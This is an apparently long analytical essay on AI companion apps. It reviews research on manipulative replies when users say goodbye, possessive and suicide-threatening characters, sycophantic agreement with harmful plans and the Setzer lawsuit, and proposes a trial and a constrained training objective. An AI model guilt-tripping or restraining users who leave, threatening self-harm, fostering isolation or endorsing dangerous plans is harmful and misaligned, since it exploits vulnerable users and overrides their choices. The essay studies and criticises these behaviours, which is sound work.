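Engagement and the user's wishes conflict most clearly when she says she is leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, so an app often receives a clear signal that an involved user is about to leave.

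The researchers then tested how six popular apps responded. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The team repeated this 200 times for each app, and two people classified each of the companion's answers.

| App | Manipulative answers to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
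| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app the team included as a contrast, 37.4% of answers (374 of 1,000) were manipulative. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In about 13% of the manipulative answers, the character tried to restrain the user, for instance by grabbing her arm.

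The audit doesn't establish that the apps trained their characters to cling because clinging is profitable. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody intended. Chai, which had published a method for rewarding longer conversations, had the lowest rate of clinging replies among the five apps, although it may have changed its methods since 2023. On Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, the team chose popular characters at random. Popular characters are quite often possessive by design, so some of those that begged the user to stay may have done so because they were written that way. Some of the milder replies, such as "You're leaving already?", are also things friends say, usually out of politeness, and the audit has no human conversations for comparison.

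Experiments gave clearer evidence of what such answers do. In one, 1,161 adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. All five lines kept people longer than the friendly goodbye.

In a later experiment, 1,137 adults read a farewell and a reply in an imaginary app, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The neutral reply was cooler than in the earlier experiment, roughly "okay, that's all". The table shows the two results side by side, but they come from different people.

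| Reply to the farewell | Further messages in the live chat | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 70 |

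The paper reports that engagement in the live chat increased by up to 14 times. This figure is large partly because people who got a friendly goodbye wrote almost nothing more. Measured by time, the longest average stay was 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the friendly goodbye.

People's answers to a questionnaire linked the extra messages to curiosity, especially about the "one more thing", and to anger, not to enjoyment. Guilt didn't explain the effect, though few people would feel guilty about leaving somebody they had known for 15 minutes. The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. Many were polite. One person offered to talk again after eight that evening, even after Jessie had grabbed their arm. Another, told that Jessie existed only for them, wrote "I'm leaving now. you're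 going to stop existing lol". A system that counted only whether the user replied would have marked Jessie's line as a success both times.

A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need a relationship to work. The line raised curiosity, but people didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did after a neutral goodbye. These results don't show whether pleading works better on someone after two months, which is the question that matters for Joanna.

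The second column of figures suggests that the clingiest replies could lose a company users. Pleading and arm-grabbing raised people's stated intention to leave the app by 24 to 28 points. But those people had read only one exchange with a companion they hadn't chosen, and people who say they would leave may not do so. After the live experiment, participants on Reddit called Jessie "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared her to an ex-girlfriend. They had come for a chat, whereas Joanna chose a possessive man on purpose and might have liked the same replies.

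That could also make the line harder to resist. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that people who saw an intention to manipulate them were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. A user has reason to suspect the company when Jessie clings, but she already has an explanation when Rafe does, because his description includes that trait.

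How a companion responds to a goodbye therefore depends largely on which kind of engagement the company rewards. If the company rewards messages per session, all five manipulative replies beat a friendly goodbye. If it rewards keeping users for a month, it may drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing, provided that users act on their stated intentions. It would have no reason to drop the "one more thing", which kept people longest and didn't make them any keener to leave. And the company couldn't tell from a record of return visits whether Joanna opened the app because she had missed Rafe or because she felt bad about how he had looked when she left.

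## What studies of companion users have found

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about why they kept returning to a companion. All had been in a romantic relationship with one when they were aged 18 to 25, and 13 shared excerpts from their chats.

One participant, a 21-year-old woman, found her companion on Character.AI. His creator had based him on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know. At first he seemed like a gentleman. He brought her earrings and other imaginary presents, and once took her to a playground and more or less proposed. Later he told her that she looked like an idiot. When she said she was putting on a dress to go to a party, he answered, "It doesn't look good. Change your clothes," and warned her that she would attract attention. When she couldn't stand his possessiveness any longer and wanted to break up,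 he threatened to kill himself if she left. She told the researchers that this scared her a lot, although she knew he wasn't a real person, and that she was afraid to try another such relationship.

This case is the closest in these studies to Rafe and Hanne's party, and it is ambiguous in the same way. Chen and Hiniker don't say whether the party was real or part of a roleplay, but her fear after the threat was real in either case.

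It probably mattered that she didn't know the book, which would have warned her that the character was difficult. Someone who has read *Wuthering Heights* knows what Heathcliff is like before messaging him. Chen and Hiniker don't name the book, so we can't compare the chatbot's lines with the author's. The threat may have come from the story, from crude ideas about mental illness that the model had learned elsewhere, or from the tendency of companion apps to try to keep users talking when they say goodbye.

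Other participants described jealousy and quarrels with companions for which the paper gives no fictional source. One woman's Character.AI companion responded with suspicion when she mentioned her boyfriend. To keep it calm, she started calling him "my boy best friend", which it reacted to slightly better. When she visited his city, she still got phone notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

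Another woman was playing a student at a lecture when her companion, the professor, became fixated on the man in the next seat. Outside that scene, the companion asked her over and over whether she really loved him. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that his companion was worried he would stop talking to her once his life improved. On the app BIMOBIMO, a companion would block his girlfriend during arguments until she won him back. She used up her free messages quickly this way and then had to pay for more.

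Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to their users. They describe "relationship-based deceptive patterns", features that exploit people's wish to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest. The paid quarrels fit this description well. But a limit on free messages also makes people pay for long, happy conversations, and a chat excerpt doesn't show what a company intended. The companions also weren't all clingy all the time. When a Replika user said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, then added, "But until then, you always have me."

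The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had 16 participants, some of whom the researchers approached because they had already posted about their companions. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025), a larger survey, found similar complaints but also can't show how common they are. Bhat collected answers from 344 Character.AI users through two Reddit communities, one of them for people recovering from heavy use. Bhat counted 77% as describing some loss of control over their use, and 74% as describing blurred or pushed boundaries. One wrote, "I tried setting a boundary, but [the character] kept pushing." Recruiting from the recovery forum probably raised these percentages a lot, and one person did the initial coding.

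One user said a character "got gentler with me over time", the kind of growth Rafe tends to lose. Another couldn't leave a character who had promised to wait forever, lonely and sad. Anyone who tried to delete their Character.AI account saw a message about losing "the love that we shared". The company wrote that message, so at least some of the clinging on the platform didn't come from a jealous character.

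### Harm from agreeable companions

A companion can also do harm by being too supportive, and most of the best-documented harmful replies are of this kind.

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of Replika, an app with customisable companions, had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They classified 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot, which they sorted into six categories: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations. People tend to post conversations that are funny, touching or alarming, so this figure is not an estimate of how often a typical user sees such behaviour. Much of the material also predates today's language models.

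The study's other classification is more useful here. It defines four roles (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler) according to whether the chatbot started the harmful behaviour and how directly it took part. Rafe would be a perpetrator if he insulted Joanna without provocation. If she said she was thinking of dropping all her friends and he told her it sounded sensible, he would be closer to an enabler. A search for jealous or cruel lines would miss that kind of encouragement.

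In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested how often companions go along with something dangerous. They used language models to create nine imaginary users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder, or the beliefs of incels, men who blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played each user, chatting with the companion for a while before raising risky subjects in 25 scenarios. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether each reply from the companion was harmful.

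Juneja and Lomidze used two popular Character.AI characters they considered neutral, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". They avoided characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully" because these could have inflated the results.

| | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges tested | 1,674 | 1,586 |
| Harmful replies overall | 15.2% | 35.7% |
| Harmful share of supportive replies to a risky plan | 71.8% | 60.3% |
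| Harmful share of supportive replies to a harmful belief | 13.8% | 34.6% |

A character can give harmful replies without having a dramatic description. The name "Arranged Girlfriend" suggests a romance story, but the harmful replies on both apps were mostly misplaced kindness. When an imaginary user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support her plan. It told a depressed user who was withdrawing from people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

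Rafe could say the same thing possessively, whereas Replika was apparently agreeing with someone who already wanted to be alone. A user who hears it every evening may end up equally isolated either way, so a developer who removed the word *possessive* from every description would still have to deal with the agreeable version.

These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the scenarios were meant to provoke bad replies. Replika gave no harmful replies in the four scenarios written specifically for anxious users. The labels are also rough. GPT-5 agreed with human judgement on harm in 86.8% of 250 Replika exchanges, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. The researchers left out the dramatic characters, so nobody can tell from this test whether "Toxic Girlfriend" would have done better or worse.

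### Well-being and loneliness

*Secret Soulmates*, a Wheatley Institute survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married said they regularly talked to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Surveys of companion users are hard to interpret because people who feel bad may be more likely to want a companion in the first place.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of Character.AI users. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the platform for more than a month, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories, totaling 464,687 messages. When asked to choose one main reason for using chatbots, only 11.8% chose companionship. But 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their most-used chatbot in their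 own words. This group included almost half of the people who had given a different main reason.

These findings fit both sides of the argument about the fictional frame. Most users say they come for something other than companionship, usually entertainment or curiosity, and they may be right. But many of the same people call the character a friend. The researchers found companion-like conversation in the chat histories of 92.9% of the users who shared them. However, their classification could count a romantic scene as companion-like even when the user was writing a story, so the histories can't settle which description is better.

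People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, on a scale that covered life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used chatbots more intensively, for whatever purpose, reported higher well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether intensity mattered differently for those seeking companionship. Their model was roughly:

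$$W = b_0 + 0.30\,I - 0.40\,C - 0.31\,(I \times C) + \text{controls}$$

Here $W$ is well-being and $I$ is intensity, a score that combines time spent, number of chatbots and how attached people feel to them. $C$ is 1 for people whose main reason is companionship and 0 for everyone else. $b_0$ is the starting value. The controls include age, gender and relationship status.

For someone who mainly wants entertainment, $C$ is 0, so each extra unit of intensity goes with 0.30 more well-being. For someone who mainly wants companionship, the same unit goes with 0.30 − 0.31, or almost no change. The gap between the two groups therefore widens with heavier use, as the paper emphasises. In this model, it widens because heavy entertainment users report more well-being than light ones, while heavy companionship users are hardly worse off than light ones.

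The study gives reason for concern about people who confide a lot. Among people seeking companionship, those more willing to tell chatbots personal things reported lower well-being, and the most personal conversations often dealt with distress and sometimes with suicidal thoughts. Both this pattern and the widening gap appeared clearly only when the researchers identified companionship by people's stated main reason, not by the relationship descriptions. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether the confiding or the low well-being came first. Someone might feel worse because she confides in Rafe every night, or confide in him because she already feels awful.

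People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The researchers found no sign that companions made up for a shortage of friends, since having few friends did not appear to matter less to the well-being of people who used them.

Experiments have had more encouraging results on loneliness, at least in the short term. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that Julian De Freitas once built a friendly, caring chatbot, talked to it for 15 minutes a day, and was surprised that it made him feel better. He and his co-authors then ran the five experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in which people who had been lonelier beforehand felt less lonely after using a companion. In Bhat's summary of related experiments, a companion reduced loneliness about as much as a brief interaction with a person did, and more than browsing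 or watching videos.

Participants in other studies describe benefits that a loneliness scale might miss. One of Bhat's respondents wrote that a character "kept me from hurting myself some nights", and was frightened by how much they needed something unreal. An autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study felt that his companion understood his problems with his family, and thought it was well worth $40.

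These benefits don't depend on jealousy, though. De Freitas instructed his chatbot to be caring, and the users who described comfort were mostly grateful for being understood. So the benefits are a good reason to keep companions available, but not to make them possessive.

AI companions that relieve loneliness can also harm users' other relationships. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary, *Love, Actually?* (2026), a randomised experiment by Jiang, Loewenstein and others, found that for some groups of people, a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than any of the surveys. Similarly, HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, on research at Aalto University, describes short-term comfort followed by possible harm to well-being and to people's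 ability to manage real relationships.

These findings can all be true. Joanna might feel less lonely after talking to Rafe on Friday evening but be lonelier in June because she has stopped going to parties. An experiment that measured her mood on Friday night would show only the benefit.

### The Sewell Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI in what *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people in AI romances, describes as immersive romantic interaction. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Her complaint identifies the main character he talked to as Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, and alleges that the product's design made him dependent on it and contributed to his death.

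A complaint is one side's account. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead, but at that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death, and the settlement doesn't establish this either way.

The case isn't clear evidence that dramatic traits are to blame, although it is often cited and is the most serious allegation about a fictional companion. Daenerys is an exiled queen trying to win back a throne, and jealousy over a lover isn't central to her story. If the complaint describes the romance accurately, much of it must have come from the chatbot's creator, the model and the conversations. Setzer was also 14, while almost all the studies above deal with adults, who may be better at keeping a story separate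 from their lives. Even if every allegation were proved, one case couldn't show what would have happened with a different character, or with the same character on an app that responded better to a child in distress.

### Five possible causes

So there are several candidates for what makes a companion harmful, and a possessive character from a novel is only one of them.

| Possible cause | Evidence that it matters | What remains uncertain |
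|---|---|---|
| The fictional source | A companion based on a book character criticised a user's clothes and threatened suicide | It is one case, and the book is unnamed |
| The character description | Many creators write possessiveness into popular characters | Characters chosen as neutral also gave harmful replies |
| The engagement reward | Chai made conversations longer by selecting engaging replies | Nobody has shown that the selected replies were more possessive |
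| Constant agreement | Most harmful replies in Juneja and Lomidze's test were supportive | The users were simulated and the scenarios extreme |
| Prior vulnerability | People with fewer close friends were likelier to seek companionship | Low well-being may come before or after the companion |

Some of these causes explain certain harms better than others. Constant agreement is a bad explanation for Rafe's sulk, because a chatbot that always agreed with Joanna would tell her to have a lovely time at Hanne's party. It is a good explanation for a companion praising somebody for skipping meals, and a possessive character description doesn't explain that at all. Engagement rewards might encourage both behaviors, since some people reply to reproach and others to praise, but that remains a guess.

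Prior vulnerability differs from the other four because it concerns the user. It may determine whether Rafe's remark about Saturdays makes Joanna laugh or keeps her at home, though it doesn't cause the remark. Attributing harm to vulnerability can sound like blaming the user, which would be a mistake. If lonely people are the most likely to want a companion, a company should expect to have them as customers.

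A companion's role may also matter, even when the role isn't dramatic. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, philosopher and coach, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction in the descriptions. Romantic partners were often associated with strong attachment and with using the chatbot to change mood. But disruption of daily life and offline relationships appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

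This doesn't fit well with the idea that romance and jealousy are the main danger. A coach who helps someone with her goals every day may take up as many evenings as Rafe does. But the signs come from interpretations of Reddit posts, not clinical assessments, and people who write about a coach may mention their disrupted lives more often because the disruption is why they wanted one.

### A trial that could separate the causes

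Researchers could vary four of these causes and measure the fifth. They could recruit adults who already wanted a companion and give each of them one for two months, about as long as Joanna has been talking to Rafe. A computer would randomly assign each companion one of two versions of each feature.

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The character is called Heathcliff | The character has an invented name and is otherwise described in the same words |
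| Description | Proud, reserved and possessive | Proud and reserved |
| Choice of reply | The app sends the draft most likely to get an answer | The app sends a draft picked at random |
| Agreement | The companion endorses the user's opinions and plans | The companion disagrees when it has a reason |

Four features with two versions each make $2^4$, or 16, different companions. Some of the odder combinations would be the most informative. For example, a companion called Heathcliff whose description leaves out *possessive* would show whether the name alone is enough to produce jealousy, and a possessive companion with an invented name would show whether jealousy appears without any connection to a novel.

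The main measurement should come from outside the chat. Each week participants could list the social plans they had made and later report which they had kept. They wouldn't have to know, or admit, that a chatbot had influenced them. The researchers would also measure well-being and loneliness before the trial and several times afterwards. Another group with no companion would help them tell whether a possessive companion leaves people worse off than having none, or only worse off than having a nicer one.

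The number of participants depends on how big an effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each of the two groups being compared, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who drop at least one plan. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give the trial a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. If, for illustration, 10% of people with an ordinary companion and 15% of those with a possessive one drop a plan, then $n$ is about 680, so the trial needs roughly 1,370 people across the 16 companion groups. The trial can answer all four questions with the same people, because half of them have each version of every feature.

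To learn whether possessiveness does more damage when the app also selects engaging replies, researchers have to compare the effect of possessiveness with and without that selection. Detecting a difference between the two effects takes about four times as many people, or nearly 5,500, as detecting an effect of the same size from possessiveness alone. The same applies to testing whether possessiveness harms lonely people more, although researchers can't assign loneliness and have to measure it at the start. These larger studies are expensive, but most of the harm may come from such combinations.

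Researchers can already run trials that vary a companion's personality. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour and measured the effects on the people who used it. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to some kind of behaviour. In its simplest form, the method replaces the model's internal state $h$ with $h + \lambda v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Researchers could use a similar vector for possessiveness to test whether a little jealousy is harmless and at what level it becomes harmful. The results would interest any developer who wants to keep Rafe recognisable.

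Kirk and colleagues chose this method partly because participants can't easily override it by telling the model to act differently. This helps control the dose, but in ordinary use Joanna can order Rafe to stop sulking. If her power to correct him protects her, a trial that removes it will make possessive companions look more dangerous than they are. Some participants should therefore have companions that obey such instructions.

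Other features of a responsible trial would make possessive companions look safer than they are. The trial would exclude children and anyone at risk of self-harm, and staff would monitor the chats and step in when necessary. It would also have to warn participants that their companion might act jealous, which nobody did for the woman who thought hers was a gentleman.

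## What a companion objective needs besides fidelity

A developer can learn from a trial which features of a companion hurt people, but not what to train for instead. A model trained only to avoid jealousy might be dull or cold, or agree with everything. Psychologists have spent decades measuring what makes partners and friends good for each other, so their work is a sensible place to look for a fuller goal.

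### What good partners do

Harry Reis and his colleagues developed the idea of perceived partner responsiveness. *Mind the Gap* describes it as the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about the most important aspects of oneself. People who see their partners this way tend to have better moods, better relationships and a stronger sense that life has meaning. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The one in *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Forecasts Behavioral Intimacy as Measured by Affectionate Touch* has 18 items, such as "My partner sees the 'real' me", which people rate from 1 to 7.

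A chatbot can do a lot of this. It can remember that Joanna's mother has an operation on Tuesday, ask about it on Wednesday and notice that Joanna sounds more frightened than she admits. But a high score on the scale wouldn't prove that Joanna was better off. A 12-item version, described in *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults*, contains only positively worded items, so it doesn't measure sulking. Any chatbot would score highly on one item, "My partner responds to my needs in a timely way". Rafe notices every Saturday that Joanna is out, and could get full marks for attention. *Feeling heard* reports a more demanding definition, in which people believe that those close to them value their needs and goals and help to fulfil them. Rafe fails by that standard because he doesn't support Joanna's goal of going to Hanne's party.

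Helping with someone's goals includes letting her choose them. Psychologists call this autonomy support. The idea comes from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. In 2006, Deci, Ryan and three others asked pairs of close friends how much each friend respected the other's point of view and choices. People who received more of this support reported better friendships. A chatbot could offer similar support by asking Joanna whether she is looking forward to the party before giving an opinion, and by accepting her answer.

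Good partners also make people feel secure. In attachment theory, a child uses a parent as a base from which to explore and a safe place to return to, and adults use partners in much the same way. Researchers measure insecurity in adults partly by asking how much they fear being abandoned. Brooke Feeney found in 2007 that people whose partners accepted their need for support became more independent over the next six months, which she called the dependency paradox. This finding is an association, but it counts against designing a companion to push people away whenever they rely on it. A companion that made people feel secure would be as warm after a week's absence as after an hour's. *Mind the Gap* links inconsistent care to insecurity, and Rafe's care is inconsistent because his warmth depends on how Joanna spends her weekend.

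Even good partners quarrel, so psychologists also study how couples recover. John Gottman and Robert Levenson filmed married couples discussing a disagreement and coded their behaviour. Couples in stable marriages had about five positive moments for every negative one. Gottman uses the term "repair attempt" for a joke, an apology or anything else that stops a quarrel from getting worse. Critics object that he fitted some of his formulas for predicting divorce to couples whose outcomes he already knew, but there is little doubt about his basic observation that happy couples argue too.

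Rafe is excellent at apologies, but the same quarrel keeps coming back. A developer who wanted to measure repair would therefore count how often the quarrel came back and ignore how touching the reconciliation was.

### What the comparison with people leaves out

All of these findings come from people who had needs of their own. If Joanna had a husband who told her he had been hoping for a quiet Saturday together, perhaps after a dreadful week, she would have a reason to consider staying in. Rafe has no such need because he hasn't lived through the week, and nothing goes badly for him while she is at the party.

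Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that these relationships matter mainly because the user perceives being in one, whether or not the AI feels anything. This explains how Joanna can feel that she owes Rafe her Saturday, but it doesn't mean that she owes it. Some uncertainty remains about the software itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, leaves open whether they have some kind of consciousness or moral status. Even if the software that plays Rafe had either, Rafe's claim to have sat alone by the fire all evening would still be false.

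So a companion objective can leave out what the partner gets from the relationship. The developer has to consider only the happiness of Joanna and the people around her, whereas a marriage counsellor has to weigh the happiness of both partners.

Rafe's lack of needs also deprives Joanna of the chance to support him. In the 2006 study of friends, people who gave more autonomy support reported better friendships, even after accounting for how much they received. Joanna can't support Rafe's autonomy, because he has no real choices for her to respect. He could pretend to need her, but then she would feel guilty about leaving somebody who was never lonely. She can get this benefit only by supporting people like Hanne, which is one reason for a companion objective to take account of her friends.

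### Building the objective in steps

The simplest objective, taken from research on role-play, is to maximize the fidelity score $F$. Suppose $F$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged over all the character's replies.

The next step is to add the user's benefit. Let $B_T$ be how much better off she is after $T$ weeks than she would have been without the companion. $B_T$ is negative if the companion has left her worse off. The developer could then train for $F + wB_T$, where the weight $w$ sets how much fidelity the developer would give up for one unit of benefit.

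A sum of this kind treats everything as exchangeable. With a low enough $w$, a beautifully written threat could make up for frightening somebody. The last step is therefore to add limits that no score can buy off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F + w\,B_T\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_k(x,y) = 0 \;\text{ for every reply and for } k = 1, 2, 3$$

As before, $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over users and their conversations. The new term $v_k(x,y)$ is 1 if the reply breaks limit $k$ and 0 otherwise. The formula omits the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The three limits might look like this in Rafe's case.

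| $k$ | Limit | A reply that breaks it | A reply that respects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threats when the user leaves | "Go, and see what you find in the morning." | "Goodnight. Mind the third stair." |
| 2 | No isolation from real people | "Hanne only invited you to make up the numbers." | "What are you giving her?" |
| 3 | No false claims of need | "I can't get through a night without you." | "I'll want to hear about the cake." |

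The limits concern Joanna's actual life. Rafe can still threaten the duke and beg Joanna's character not to leave the ballroom, though any product would need a way to tell a scene from a real plan.

There is a good case for keeping the list short. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody anticipated. It gives the example of a model that always recommends professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest, and learns from the rule that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. But Anthropic also says that rules make most sense when mistakes are severe, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A companion that threatens suicide when somebody tries to break up with it is making a severe mistake. The lack of a firm commitment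 would also invite manipulation here, because a company that earns money from long conversations has a reason to find exceptions.

The first limit also resembles corrigibility, an older principle in AI safety that people should be able to change a system or shut it down without it resisting. Kirk and colleagues apply this to companions that use emotional tactics to stop users from ending the relationship. Ending a conversation is a minor form of shutdown, so Rafe shouldn't make it difficult for a user to say goodnight.

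### Heathcliff's replies, scored again

We can now apply the objective to the Heathcliff chatbot and the user who is seeing friends on Saturday. The possessive reply ("They had you last Saturday too. I keep count, if you do not.") scored 0.95 for fidelity, and the generous reply, which told her to stay as late as she liked, scored 0.65. Suppose the developer estimates that the possessive reply lowers her benefit by 0.2 and the generous one raises it by 0.1. These numbers are invented too.

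| Objective | Possessive reply | Generous reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity alone | 0.95 | 0.65 | Possessive |
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.5$ | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70 | Possessive |
| Weighted sum, $w = 2$ | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85 | Generous |
| Either sum, with the limits | Excluded by limit 2 | 0.70 or 0.85 | Generous |

The two replies tie when $w$ is exactly 1, so a developer could choose a weight of 2 and do without the limits only with a good estimate of the harm. A single reproach rarely makes anyone cancel anything, so its measured effect may be tiny. If the possessive reply lowers her benefit by only 0.02 and the generous one raises it by 0.01, the possessive reply still scores higher at a weight of 2, with 0.91 against 0.67, and the developer would need a weight above 10 to reverse the result. The damage comes from hearing such reproaches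 dozens of times a year, but the effect of each one is small enough for good writing to outweigh.

Training also changes how likely a reply is without ruling it out. With the original estimates, a weight of 2 and the same training settings as before ($\beta = 0.1$), the possessive reply would still appear about 5% of the time. If Joanna mentioned her plans twice a week, she would get about five such replies a year. A limit on the average rate also lets some through. If the developer allowed one violation in every thousand replies, a user who got 100 replies a day could receive 36 violations a year. Under a hard limit, the app discards the possessive reply before it compares the scores, so the reply's fidelity no longer matters.

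The weak point of a hard limit is the checker that decides what to discard. The possessive reply contains no threat, insult or request that she stay. A checker that looked only for those would let it through, so the second limit has to cover reproaches for seeing other people. But an overly sensitive checker could also discard "Go, then. I have the dogs for company," which might be a guilt trip but is more likely Heathcliff being proud.

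If that line passes, it is the best of the three. With a fidelity score of 0.90, it beats the generous reply at either weight (0.90 against 0.70 or 0.85), even if it does not benefit her at all. The limit lowers Heathcliff's fidelity by 0.05, and the line keeps his dogs. Fidelity is still useful here because it stops the model from choosing the generous reply, whose kindness is more generic.

### Disagreement without coercion

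A companion could respect all three limits by agreeing with everything. Suppose Joanna comes home from a terrible meeting and says she is going to resign by email tonight. Rafe says that they never deserved her and that she should send it. He hasn't threatened her, criticised her friends or claimed to need her, and his contempt for her employers fits his proud character. But the next morning she may wish someone had told her to wait.

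Language models tend to agree too much, which researchers call sycophancy. According to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, models affirm users about 50% more often than people do. In more than 391,000 messages from users who had bad outcomes, over 70% showed sycophancy. We can't tell whether agreement caused those outcomes, because nobody did the same count for users who were fine. The article plausibly attributes sycophancy to training, in which people rate single replies and tend to prefer agreeable ones, but never see the effects of months of agreement.

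It also reports that sycophantic systems make people more certain that they are right and less willing to repair conflicts with others. In a companion, this may be as bad as jealousy. If Joanna quarrels with Hanne and Rafe agrees every night that Hanne was wrong, the friendship could end even if Rafe never says anything possessive.

Adding $B_T$ to the objective helps, but it can miss harm that comes after the measurement period. If Rafe tells Joanna that her unpublished novel is a masterpiece, she may be happier for all eight weeks of the measurement and only then start sending it to publishers. OpenAI handles the equivalent problem in ChatGPT by making truthfulness a default that changes only if the user explicitly asks (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A companion could follow the same rule for matters outside the story. Rafe can call the duke a coward whenever he likes,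 but he should tell Joanna what he thinks of her third chapter unless she has asked him not to.

Kirk and colleagues argue more broadly for some resistance. They suggest that a relationship that always gives people what they want immediately may leave them less able to do things for themselves, and they mention "friction by design", which means deliberately making help harder to get. They also share Knox and colleagues' worry that companions who never object could make people worse at compromise. Both ideas are hypotheses, and a patient companion might just as easily make its user more patient with her friends. The case for friction is strongest when the user has stated a goal, such as finishing a novel or being less hot-headed at work.

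The friction from Rafe's jealousy might make Joanna better at handling difficult men, as a defender of his might say, if she had chosen to practise. But his complaint about Saturday is about what he wants, and she can't settle it by finding anything out. An objection to the resignation letter is about her interests, and she can check the reason for it against her own memory. Rafe could say, "You wrote to your sister in that temper once. It took you until June to mend it. Send it at noon, if you still want to."

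This reply is blunt, but it isn't coercive, because it gives her a reason and leaves the decision to her. Rafe also shouldn't punish her for ignoring his advice. A developer can test this by running the conversation twice from that point, once with the user taking the advice and once with her sending the letter immediately. In the second version, Rafe may say that he thinks she was wrong, but becoming cold toward her would be a punishment.

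Rafe should also know when to drop a subject. Anthropic says people find moralising and paternalism disrespectful, and flattery and fostering isolation corrosive. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and counts it as a violation if the model first makes the user justify the idea. Rafe needn't comment on minor matters like a second slice of cake, and raising the letter once is probably enough, since Joanna is an adult who can send an email without his approval.

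### Proposals and policies, tried on Heathcliff

Others have proposed standards for how a chatbot should behave when people become attached to it. We can compare these standards by applying each one to a Heathcliff companion that keeps count of someone's Saturdays.

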